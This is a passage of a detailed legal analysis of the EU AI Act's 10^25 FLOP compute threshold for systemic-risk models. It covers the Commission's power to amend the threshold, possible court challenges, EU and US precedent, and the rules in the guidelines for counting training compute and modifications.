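The Commission's online version of the Act still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026. The AI Board met again on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a review of technological developments in its account of the meeting, but no plan for the threshold. The Commission could still adopt a delegated act before the end of the year, but the new threshold would not normally apply before March 2027.

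An outdated threshold now has greater consequences for developers. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and ignoring a request can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

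### Whether 10^25 is too low

The case for raising the threshold is that 10^25 FLOP is now a poor sign that a model matches the most advanced ones. The amount of compute a developer needs to match the leaders depends on how much they use and how much more efficient its own methods are:

compute needed to match the leaders ≈ leaders' training compute ÷ developer's efficiency advantage

Algorithmic progress that every developer shares does not reduce the fraction of the leaders' compute that a smaller developer needs to match their models, because those models improve too. The smaller developer catches up only if it has better methods than the leaders or can copy their results, for example by distillation.

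If the leading models use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using 10^25 FLOP would have to be 50 times as efficient to match them. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the estimate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, that is a lead of more than four years. A developer using 10^26 FLOP would have to be only five times as efficient, a lead of about 21 months. The calculation ignores distillation and differences in training data, but it suggests that a model just above 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be at the frontier.

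A low threshold also burdens developers whose models are not at the frontier. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will reach it, and then either comply with the extra duties or argue that their model is less capable. Developers of open-source models also lose their exemption from some documentation duties when their models enter the systemic-risk class. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would restore that exemption for many open-source models that fall between the current threshold and the new one.

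DeepSeek's example, however, suggests that a higher threshold could miss capable models. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but only after finding it and gathering evidence about it. If a lower threshold covered the model, the provider would have to notify the Commission. Even the industry submission that asked for 10^26 acknowledged that a compute threshold can miss efficient models.

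If the threshold is too low, the provider of a harmless model can rebut the presumption, at some expense. If it is too high, a dangerous model may reach the market without the required risk assessment before the Commission notices. This difference is a reason to set the threshold somewhat below the frontier, but not to keep the same number indefinitely as the frontier advances.

In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026 as new models gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities. They ask the EU to enforce the existing rules fully and to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their compute use. As Uuk summarises the letter, they do not ask for a different threshold. Their evidence concerns the latest models, which a threshold of 10^26 would probably still cover.

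Frequent changes would make the rules less predictable, a tension Bertuzzi also identified in April 2026. Developers plan large training runs months in advance, and a company that has set up a compliance programme gains little from an exemption that the Commission might soon reverse. But the Commission has not changed the threshold since the Act entered into force in August 2024, so a single well-explained increase would create little instability.

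The case for raising the threshold is stronger, provided the Commission also uses its power to add benchmarks. A higher threshold would exclude models that have fallen behind, and benchmarks could identify efficient models that fall below it. But benchmarks are harder to set. Although the industry submission prefers capability tests to compute in principle, it acknowledges that models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests and that the field lacks a standard approach. A compute figure is easier to agree on, which may explain why the Commission gave it priority over the qualitative criteria.

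### Whether anyone can challenge the delay

Article 97 lets the Parliament and the Council stop the Commission from changing the threshold, but gives them no way to make the Commission change it. They could pass a new law, but only the Commission can normally propose one. Their remaining option is to bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU, asking the EU courts to declare that the Commission has unlawfully failed to adopt a measure.

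Sweden won such a case against the Commission in 2015. The EU's 2012 regulation on biocidal products, such as disinfectants and pesticides for non-agricultural use, restricts active substances that disrupt the hormone system. It required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, delegated acts setting scientific criteria for identifying them. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued in July 2014. The Council supported Sweden, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016). So did the Parliament, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Finland, according to FleishmanHillard's *Endocrine Disrupters (ED)*.

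The Commission argued that its proposed criteria had drawn criticism in the summer of 2013, both for their scientific basis and for their likely effect on the internal market, and that it first needed to assess the impact of the different options. The General Court of the European Union rejected both arguments in its *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015). It held that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to act by the deadline, despite criticism of its draft. The legislature had already balanced health protection against the internal market, and the Commission could not reopen that balance. The regulation did not require an impact assessment, and even if it had, that would not have excused the delay.

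The judgment would help a claimant under the AI Act because it shows that the Commission can break the law by failing to adopt a delegated act, and that controversy over the act's content does not excuse the failure once a duty to act exists. Article 51(3) also uses the word "shall", and the Commission accepts that it must adjust the threshold when necessary.

Article 51(3) sets no deadline, which makes it much harder to challenge the Commission for delay. In Sweden's case, the court had only to compare a date in the regulation with the Commission's record. Under Article 51(3), the claimant would have to prove that a change had become necessary and that the Commission had waited too long. The words "when necessary" also make the Commission's obligation conditional, whereas the court emphasised that the obligation in Sweden's case was unconditional.

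The Commission may usually choose when to adopt delegated acts if the basic law does not specify timing, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The 2026 Omnibus strengthens the Commission's position. It requires the Commission to adopt certain other delegated acts, on high-risk AI systems, by 2 August 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The legislators thus set a deadline where they wanted one, and they did not add one to Article 51(3).

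A claimant could reply that this freedom has limits, because if the Commission could wait indefinitely, "shall" would have no effect and the recital's expectation of adjustments over time would mean little. The claimant could also cite Regnier's statement that large numbers of models were probably already above the threshold in 2025. The Commission would answer that in the same statement Regnier described pressure in the opposite direction, and that it needs time to weigh the two. EU courts usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions unless it has made a manifest error, so a challenge brought now would probably fail. A later challenge would have a better chance if frontier models had advanced much further and the Commission had still given no reason for keeping 10^25.

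Companies would also struggle to challenge a failure to amend the threshold. Under Article 265, a private claimant can complain only about the failure to adopt an act addressed to it or, under the case law, one that would concern it directly and individually, and a new threshold would apply to every developer. A company would do better to try to rebut the presumption for its own model and, if the Commission rejected its arguments, to challenge that decision.

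Member states do not have to meet this test. A government must first call on the Commission to act, and can sue if the Commission has not stated its position within two months. If the Commission clearly refuses, the government must instead bring an action to annul the refusal. Winning a failure-to-act case would not set a new threshold, because the court can find that the Commission failed to act but cannot write the delegated act. The subtitle of *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars* (Roger, 2017) suggests that the court "may need to strike back later". The Commission adopted the criteria for biocidal products only in September 2017, 21 months after it lost the case over its failure to adopt them.

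France is the most obvious candidate to bring a case, since it supported Sweden's action and was the first to ask for a new AI threshold. Even without a lawsuit, a formal call to act would pressure the Commission to say whether it considers a change necessary and, if not, to explain why.

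## What the Commission may not change under that power

Article 290(1) TFEU allows the Commission to use delegated acts only to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of a law, as quoted in a commentary by the German policy institute cep. Only the Parliament and the Council may decide the essential elements. The law that grants the power must define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration.

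A new compute threshold could therefore be unlawful either because it changes something essential or because it goes beyond the wording of Article 51(3). No court has ruled on Article 51(3), so the best guide is a few judgments on other subjects, including border patrols, traffic data and vacuum cleaners.

### What counts as essential

The rule is older than Article 290. In 1970, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in Köster (case 25/70) that the legislature must adopt "the basic elements of the matter to be dealt with" and may leave the rest to others. *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (Chamon, 2018) describes Article 290 as codifying that judgment.

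The Court of Justice of the European Union did not explain in Köster how to tell a basic element from a detail. It gave a fuller test in *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (C-355/10, 2012). The Schengen Borders Code, which governs the EU's external borders, allowed "additional measures" on border surveillance without a new law. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea patrols that let border guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. The Parliament challenged the rules in court and won.

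The Court reasoned that giving guards these powers meant weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature. It added that the powers could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The Court also held that deciding what is essential must rest on objective factors that judges can review, taking account of the field. It rejected the argument by the Council and the Commission that the legislature decides this for itself. The case arose under an older procedure, but den Heijer and Tauschinsky (2013), in *Where human rights meet administrative law*, consider the Court's reading of "essential elements" helpful for Article 290 too.

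Later judgments show that the test is not easy to meet. Chamon notes that in a 2015 case about Europol, the EU's police agency, the Court rejected the Parliament's suggestion that any measure affecting fundamental rights touches an essential element. In Czech Republic v Commission (C-696/15 P), decided in 2017, the Commission had required member states to set up independent bodies to check on firms that supply road and parking information. The Czech government objected that the underlying directive mentioned no such bodies. It lost because the requirement involved no political choice. The bodies could only collect information and write reports, and firms had to do little more than describe their services and declare that they complied.

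The Court still corrected the lower court, the General Court, which had reasoned that a measure within the wording of the power necessarily leaves the essential elements unchanged. Whether a measure fits the wording and whether it changes essential elements are separate tests. Chamon gives the example of monitoring bodies with powers to search premises and impose fines, which might fit the wording of the directive but which only the legislature could create.

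Courts also review both limits without the deference they give the Commission on technical questions. In Dyson v Commission (C-44/16 P), the vacuum cleaner company challenged energy-label rules based on tests with an empty dust container, although the directive referred to energy consumption during use. The General Court deferred to the Commission's view that tests with a loaded container were not yet reliable. The Court of Justice held that deferring was a legal error, because the Commission has no discretion over the limits of its own mandate. Under the AI Act, courts would thus give the Commission some latitude on how much compute a frontier model needs, but none on whether Article 51(3) permits a particular kind of change.

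### Amending and supplementing

In March 2016, the Court distinguished the power to amend from the power to supplement in Parliament v Commission (C-286/14). A regulation on transport funding had empowered the Commission to adopt delegated acts "detailing" the funding priorities, and the Commission did so by adding a new part to the regulation's annex. The Court annulled the act. A power to amend allows the Commission to change or delete non-essential text that the legislature wrote, while a power to supplement only allows it to fill in what the legislature left open, in a separate act that respects the whole of the existing law. "Detailing" meant supplementing, so the Commission should have adopted a separate act instead of adding to the annex.

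Article 51(3) allows the Commission to "amend" the thresholds, so it can replace 10^25 in the text of the Act. The Commission may only "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, which requires a separate act consistent with the rest of Article 51.

Recital 173 in the preamble, available as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, describes a power to amend "the threshold, benchmarks and indicators", including by supplementing the last two. This is broader than Article 51(3), but a recital cannot enlarge a power that the article grants in narrower terms. The recital's singular "threshold" is also some evidence that the plural in Article 51(3) was a mistake and that only the figure of 10^25 can be amended.

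### Whether the number itself is essential

There is a respectable argument that the Commission may not change the number at all:

1. Deciding which companies owe systemic-risk duties is a political choice.
2. The number decides which companies owe them.
3. Therefore only the Parliament and the Council may change the number.

If this is right, Article 51(3) is invalid to the extent that it covers the number, and even a modest increase would be unlawful. Recital 173 shows that the legislature thought it could delegate the matter, but after C-355/10 that opinion does not settle the question.

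The first premise is sound. The duties are costly for developers and exist to protect the public, so someone has to weigh the two interests against each other. France and Germany asked for a higher threshold to help their own companies, which is not a technical reason.

The closest precedent involving a numerical limit also supports this side. The EU's Euro 6 standard limits a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides to 80 mg per kilometre. When the Commission introduced tests on real roads, it allowed 168 mg for a transitional period and 120 mg after that, to account for uncertainty in the measurements. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and the General Court of the European Union held that the limit was an essential element that the Commission could not amend (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The Court of Justice of the European Union set that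 judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case (*The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It never decided whether the limit was essential, so the 2018 reasoning is no longer binding but has not been refuted.

The reply is that the legislature made its political choice in Article 3(64), under which high-impact capabilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this view, 10^25 is only a presumption that helps officials find such models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also pose "systemic risk" as Article 3(65) separately defines it, which would separate the number further from the legal test. The Euro 6 limit was different because 80 mg was the standard itself rather than evidence of something else. In that case, the Commission also had power only over test procedures,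 whereas Article 51(3) expressly mentions the thresholds.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) still expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it supplies an actual cutoff. The threshold determines who has to notify the Commission and argue against the presumption, which is a real burden, but it does not settle who is bound.

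The Court has also allowed delegations with more serious consequences. In 2015 it upheld a power to suspend, by delegated act, the visa exemption for all nationals of a non-EU country. That case is only indirect support, because the dispute was about which type of Commission act was appropriate. The chance that a court would strike down the power to change the number is probably below 10%. The argument against the power still matters for more ambitious acts, because the reply to it holds only while the number serves the definition in Article 3(64).

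### Five possible delegated acts

Chamon recommends comparing the aims and content of the basic law with the content of the Commission's act, then asking how the two fit together. The table applies that approach to five acts the Commission might adopt. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely an EU court is to agree, based on the facts as of December 2026.

| Delegated act | Verdict | Confidence |
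|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 | Lawful | 90% |
| Lower the threshold to 10^24 | Unlawful | 70% |
| Raise it so far that it covers no model | Unlawful | 90% |
| Replace training compute with a benchmark score | Unlawful | 75% |
| Exempt open-weight models | Unlawful | 95% |

**Raising the threshold to 10^26** is the kind of change Article 51(3) is for. The Commission may amend this figure, and the new one would better match the definition of high-impact capabilities, because a model just above 10^25 is now unlikely to be at the frontier. The main danger is that the Commission justifies the change badly. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as examples of reasons for a change. If the Commission justified the increase mainly as relief for European companies, it would be pursuing an aim that the article does not contain.

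**Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP.** A lower threshold must also reflect the state of the art. If the leading models use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier example, a developer using 10^24 would have to be 500 times as efficient to match them. If efficiency doubles every nine months, that is a lead of nearly seven years. The presumption would therefore be wrong for almost every model it newly covered. If the Commission lowered the threshold because some small models are dangerous, it would be substituting its own test for the legislature's, which compares a model with the most advanced ones.

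The Act already provides for exceptions in Article 51(1)(b). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this provision to designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, even though it is below the threshold. This conclusion is only moderately certain because courts would defer to the Commission's technical evidence. Proof that distillation or better algorithms had made many 10^24 FLOP models as capable as the leading models would change it.

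The Commission may not raise the threshold so high that it covers no model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so at least one model always has them. A threshold above every model, such as 10^30, therefore cannot reflect the state of the art. Models could still be regulated through designation or a finding that they have high-impact capabilities, but the change would in effect repeal the presumption, which the legislature included so that the Commission would not have to find every such model itself. South Korea's government, by contrast, could start with a threshold that it believed no model met.

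**Replacing training compute with a benchmark score.** The two tests give different results here. A good capability test is closer to the definition in Article 3(64) than a count of operations is, so the change might leave the essential elements intact. The wording of the power is harder to satisfy. Article 51(2) creates a presumption based on "the cumulative amount of computation", and deleting that measure does more than amend a threshold. Benchmarks come under the power to supplement, which does not extend to removing text. Developers would also lose the ability to predict their status before training.

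The Commission's best argument is the broader wording of Recital 173, which makes this conclusion less certain. An easier option would be to keep the compute threshold and specify in a separate act which test results show high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a), which would very probably be lawful.

**Exempting open-weight models.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In Article 53(2), the legislature denied the open-source exemption to such models with systemic risk. Article 97's list of delegated powers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes Article 53(5) and (6) but not 53(2).

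The Commission cannot use Article 51(3) to treat open models differently from closed ones, because whether a developer publishes its parameters has no bearing on how much compute a frontier model needs. This objection applies to a split threshold, such as 10^26 for open models and 10^25 for closed ones. A general increase to 10^26 avoids it because the increase would apply to every developer.

DK Recycling (C-540/14 P) supports the same conclusion. A German company wanted free carbon allowances on grounds of hardship, and the Court held that the Commission could not have created a hardship exemption, because the legislature had chosen harmonised rules for each sector. Chamon finds the reasoning "remarkably curt" and thinks the answer should have depended on how the Commission drafted the exemption. The case also concerned individual companies rather than a whole category. Even so, the 2026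 amendments to the AI Act show how the legislature grants a power to exempt when it wants to. Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit certain duties for high-risk products where other EU laws give equivalent protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Article 51(3) contains no comparable power.

### Who could sue

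Member states, the Parliament and the Council can ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act without showing that it affects them. In C-355/10 the Council argued that the Parliament could not sue because it had not used its veto. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument because political scrutiny cannot replace review by a court. If the Parliament failed to gather the 361 votes needed for an objection, it could therefore still challenge the new threshold in court.

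Companies face a harder test under Article 263(4) TFEU. Before the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, they could challenge an act not addressed to them only if it concerned them directly and individually, which is very difficult to show with a general rule. They can now also challenge a "regulatory act", a category that includes delegated acts, if it concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an act concerns a claimant directly only if it directly affects the claimant's legal situation and leaves no discretion to those who carry it out.

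A developer with a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could probably meet this test if the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24. The new threshold would require it to notify the Commission without any further decision. Dyson challenged the vacuum cleaner rules by the same route. The Commission might reply that its later decision on whether the developer had rebutted the presumption is an implementing measure, but the duty to notify would come before that decision.

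Private parties would find it much harder to challenge an act that removes duties. If the Commission exempted open-weight models, the developer of a closed model would have the same obligations as before and would probably lack standing, however much the exemption helped its rivals. A safety campaign group would have an even weaker claim. The three cities failed for a related reason. The emission limits did not stop them from restricting traffic, so their legal position had not changed. Three of the four acts that are probably unlawful could loosen the rules, and only governments and EU institutions could realistically challenge a pure exemption.

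A direct action must normally begin within about two months of publication. A company that misses the deadline can still challenge the threshold indirectly when it contests a later decision about its own model. DK Recycling unsuccessfully used this route against the Commission's general rules on carbon allowances.

If a claimant wins, the previous threshold would normally return, but not always at once. In C-286/14, the Court kept the annulled act in force for up to six months so that the Commission could replace it. The General Court would have kept the car emission limits in force for a year. Developers might therefore have to follow a threshold for months after a court finds it unlawful.

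## Changing which models are covered without changing the number

The Commission can change which models the AI Act covers without changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto such a change. It can redefine which computation counts, decide when a modified model has a new provider, or designate a single model. It can also remove a model from coverage by accepting its provider's rebuttal, or not enforce the rules.

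The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its views on counting and modification. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offers the version of 18 July 2025.

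The Commission can change guidance quickly, as it did with one compute figure in the guidelines. The Act puts documentation and copyright duties on providers of all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, but does not specify how much compute makes a model general-purpose. The guidelines' indicative criterion is more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold because several of the small models used to set the lower one were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. It published the final text 87 days after opening the consultation, whereas a delegated act would take at least twice as long.

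The 10^23 FLOP figure has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

### What counts as training compute

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training but doesn't list what counts toward it. Recital 111 includes compute used to improve the model before deployment, such as for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). From this, the Commission derives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

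Providers may leave out compute spent on evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments. They may also leave out compute spent training the parent model in distillation and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers. They count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, but may leave it out if the data is publicly accessible.

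Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by having its answers scored. The total depends on the rule:

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Synthetic data left out | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

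The model and its abilities are the same in every row, so the counting rule alone decides whether the presumption applies. Under the current guidelines, the developer is above the threshold if it keeps the synthetic data private. On a literal reading, it could get below the threshold by publishing the data. The Commission might object. It excludes public synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material, but a developer that generated the data can easily tell the difference.

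In this example, the permitted error is larger than the disputed item. Providers may choose how to estimate compute if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 is still within that margin if the true total is 1.17 × 10^25. Near the threshold, an honest choice of method can therefore matter as much as the rule on synthetic data.

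Excluding the parent model's training compute has a much larger effect. Suppose a small model trained with 10^24 FLOP is distilled from a parent trained with 5 × 10^26. The provider counts only the compute used for its own training and for generating any private data, which may leave it far below the threshold. If the Commission required it to add the parent's training, the total would be about 50 times the threshold. That change would cover many small distilled models that even a threshold of 10^24 would miss. The European Commission has said that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

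### When a modified model has a new provider

Developers often release several versions of a model from one pre-training run. The European Commission treats all of them as one model if the same provider made them, even when each has a new name. This affects deadlines, because models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission accepts that a new release may still benefit from that transition period if it comes from an older pre-training run.

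The Commission describes this as its position "for now" because it finds it hard to tell which changes are large enough to create a new model. If it decided that a major round of reinforcement learning creates a new model, some providers would lose the rest of their transition period without any change to the Act or the threshold.

The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses one third of the original training compute:

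modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3

For an original model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This substitute can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For example, a company modifying a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have a limit of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if it could estimate the original compute, but a limit 50 times lower if it could not.

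The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third limit, so the rule mainly exempts companies that adapt other developers' models. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The guidelines count the training behind any weights a developer builds on, so the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so the modifier would not normally become a provider, and the original developer never crossed the threshold. The gap exists for original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Since the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could close the gap in a particular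 case by finding that the modification significantly changed the model.

### Designating a single model

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, and the types of input and output. The Commission also considers benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last criteria concern the model's reach. They are the number of registered users and the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

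The criteria on reach probably do not let the Commission designate a model that is well behind the frontier only because it is popular. The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) suggest that the Commission could, but the provider would have the better argument. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a designation based only on popularity would regulate a risk that the definition leaves out.

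A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only with objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. It has to go to court to argue that the original decision was wrong. If the Commission maintains the designation after a reassessment, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

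The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(1) if the model has high-impact capabilities and its provider fails to notify the Commission. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the high-impact condition, and the provider may be fined for the delay.

Designation can only add models to the regulated class. To use it in place of a lower threshold, the Commission would have to gather evidence and give reasons for each model. That makes it slow, but much easier to defend than a general reduction to 10^24, which would probably be unlawful.

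### Accepting rebuttals and declining to enforce

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can submit a rebuttal with its notification, though Article 52(2) allows one only "exceptionally". The evidence can include benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The provider cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as evidence that the model has none.

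The Commission asks whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a good case if the most advanced models use 5 × 10^26.

A provider that submits a rebuttal must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

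The Commission could produce much of the effect of a higher threshold by accepting rebuttals generously. This would be lawful if each decision rested on evidence about the model in question, because the legal test compares that model with the most advanced models at the time. But if rebuttals succeeded for nearly every model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, they would no longer be exceptional, and the Commission would have strong evidence that it needed to amend the threshold. If the Commission announced that it would accept every rebuttal below 10^26 FLOP, it would go further, because it would be replacing individual assessment with a new number.

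The AI Office can also choose not to use its powers. According to an AI Office FAQ summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use formal powers where discussion is not enough. The office has since sent formal requests for information, and Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

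A developer has less protection when the office holds back from enforcing the rules than when it accepts a rebuttal. The developer's duties remain, the office may change its mind, and companies that build products on the model can file a complaint under Article 89(2).

US federal courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that such refusals are presumptively unreviewable, but left open a possible exception for a general policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its statutory responsibilities. A promise never to enforce a compute threshold against models below some higher figure might fall within that exception, but a decision to pursue the largest developers first almost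 certainly would not.

### Counting under American law

The American state statutes settle some questions that the EU leaves to guidance. Their shared definition of a frontier model expressly counts compute used for later reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, so no agency in these states could exclude any of that compute.

The definitions do not mention synthetic data. If every figure in the earlier example were ten times larger, pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 9 × 10^25 operations, and synthetic data would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26. A developer could argue that generating data happens before the "training run", while the state could reply that the run would be impossible without the data. In California, a court would probably decide whether synthetic data counts in a case brought by the attorney general, since SB 53 gives no agency the power to make rules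 on it.

The state definitions also contain no one-third rule. If a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the total including the original run exceeds the threshold. The company could argue that it should count only its own work because it did not train the original model. The EU's guidance gives such a company a figure it can use for planning, though a court might not accept it.

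At the federal level, an agency's freedom to issue guidance depends on whether the guidance is a legislative or an interpretive rule. A legislative rule, which creates duties with the force of law, normally needs notice and comment, while an interpretive rule, which explains existing duties, does not. Courts classify a document by what it does, whatever the agency calls it. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency can also change an interpretive rule without notice and comment.

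Three federal appeals cases show how courts treat numbers in guidance:

- In American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration (1993), a regulation required mine operators to report diagnoses of lung disease. The agency's policy letters specified the X-ray score that counted as a diagnosis. The court accepted this as an interpretation of "diagnosis".
- In Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture (1996), a regulation required animal enclosures to be strong enough to contain the animals. An internal memorandum required an eight-foot fence around dangerous ones. The court held that the department could not derive eight feet from the regulation by interpretation and needed notice and comment.
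- In Community Nutrition Institute v. Young (1987), the FDA had announced a limit of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a mould toxin, in corn. The agency called the limit a statement of policy, but the court found that it had treated the limit as binding and should have used notice and comment.

If Congress enacted a compute threshold, guidance on whether "training" includes generating synthetic data would resemble the X-ray policy, because it would explain a word in the statute. A rule that modifications count only above one third of the original compute would be closer to the eight-foot fence. One quarter, one third and one half may all be sensible, and the word "modification" does not help to choose between them. An agency could reduce the risk by treating the fraction as a starting point and considering evidence in each case.

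California's administrative procedure law is stricter than the federal one. It generally requires formal rulemaking even for an interpretation, if an agency applies it as a general rule. In Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw (1996), the California Supreme Court held that a labour agency's written enforcement policy was void because the agency had skipped that procedure. If the legislature later gave a California agency power to enforce SB 53, the agency could not safely issue a counting guide like the Commission's without formal rulemaking.

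### When guidance becomes amendment

EU courts also judge a document by its effect rather than its label. In 1994 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on pension funds that the member states could not agree on, then published a communication with similar content. France sued, and in 1997 the Court of Justice annulled the communication (C-57/95). The Commission had presented it as an explanation of the treaty rules, but the Court found that it imposed new obligations, which the Commission had no power to create.

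Guidance that really is non-binding is harder to challenge directly. When the French banking federation challenged guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that nobody could seek their annulment in a direct action, because they had no binding effect (C-911/19). But a national court could still ask whether the authority had exceeded its powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a provider would normally argue that guidance exceeds the Commission's powers when challenging a decision about its own model.

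In both legal systems, the test is therefore whether officials could have reached the rule by interpreting the law, and whether they allow a different result in an individual case. The current guidelines mostly meet this test. The figure of 10^23 is a reasonable estimate of the compute used to train the billion-parameter models in recital 98, and the Commission allows exceptions to it. Recital 111 supports including synthetic data. It would also make a blanket exclusion hard to defend, so the Commission could not lawfully adopt the 9 × 10^24 total for every developer in the same position as the one in the earlier example.

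The one-third rule has less support in the Act, which does not say when a modifier becomes a provider. It is defensible mainly because it is only indicative and relieves most modifiers of duties. The most vulnerable provision is the presumption that a modified systemic-risk model also has high-impact capabilities once its modifier becomes a provider. Article 51(2) bases its presumption on compute alone. This usually makes no difference, because the original training already puts the cumulative total above 10^25. It would matter if the original were a designated model below the threshold, since the Commission would then be imposing a notification duty that the Act does not clearly contain.

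A rule that weighted operations by their numerical precision would be a clearer case of disguised amendment. Developers increasingly train with less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. The Act counts floating-point operations without weighting them by precision, and the guidelines count every operation equally. If the Commission instead counted each eight-bit operation as a quarter of an operation, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, all of them eight-bit, would count as 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the threshold. For models trained this way, the change would have the same effect as raising the threshold to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but without the three-month objection period.

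The Commission can change its guidelines for the future, but it cannot ignore them while they stand. In Dansk Rørindustri (C-189/02 P, 2005), a case about competition fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. A developer that followed the published counting rules in good faith would therefore have a strong defence against a fine for the period before the Commission changed them, although it might have to comply from then on.

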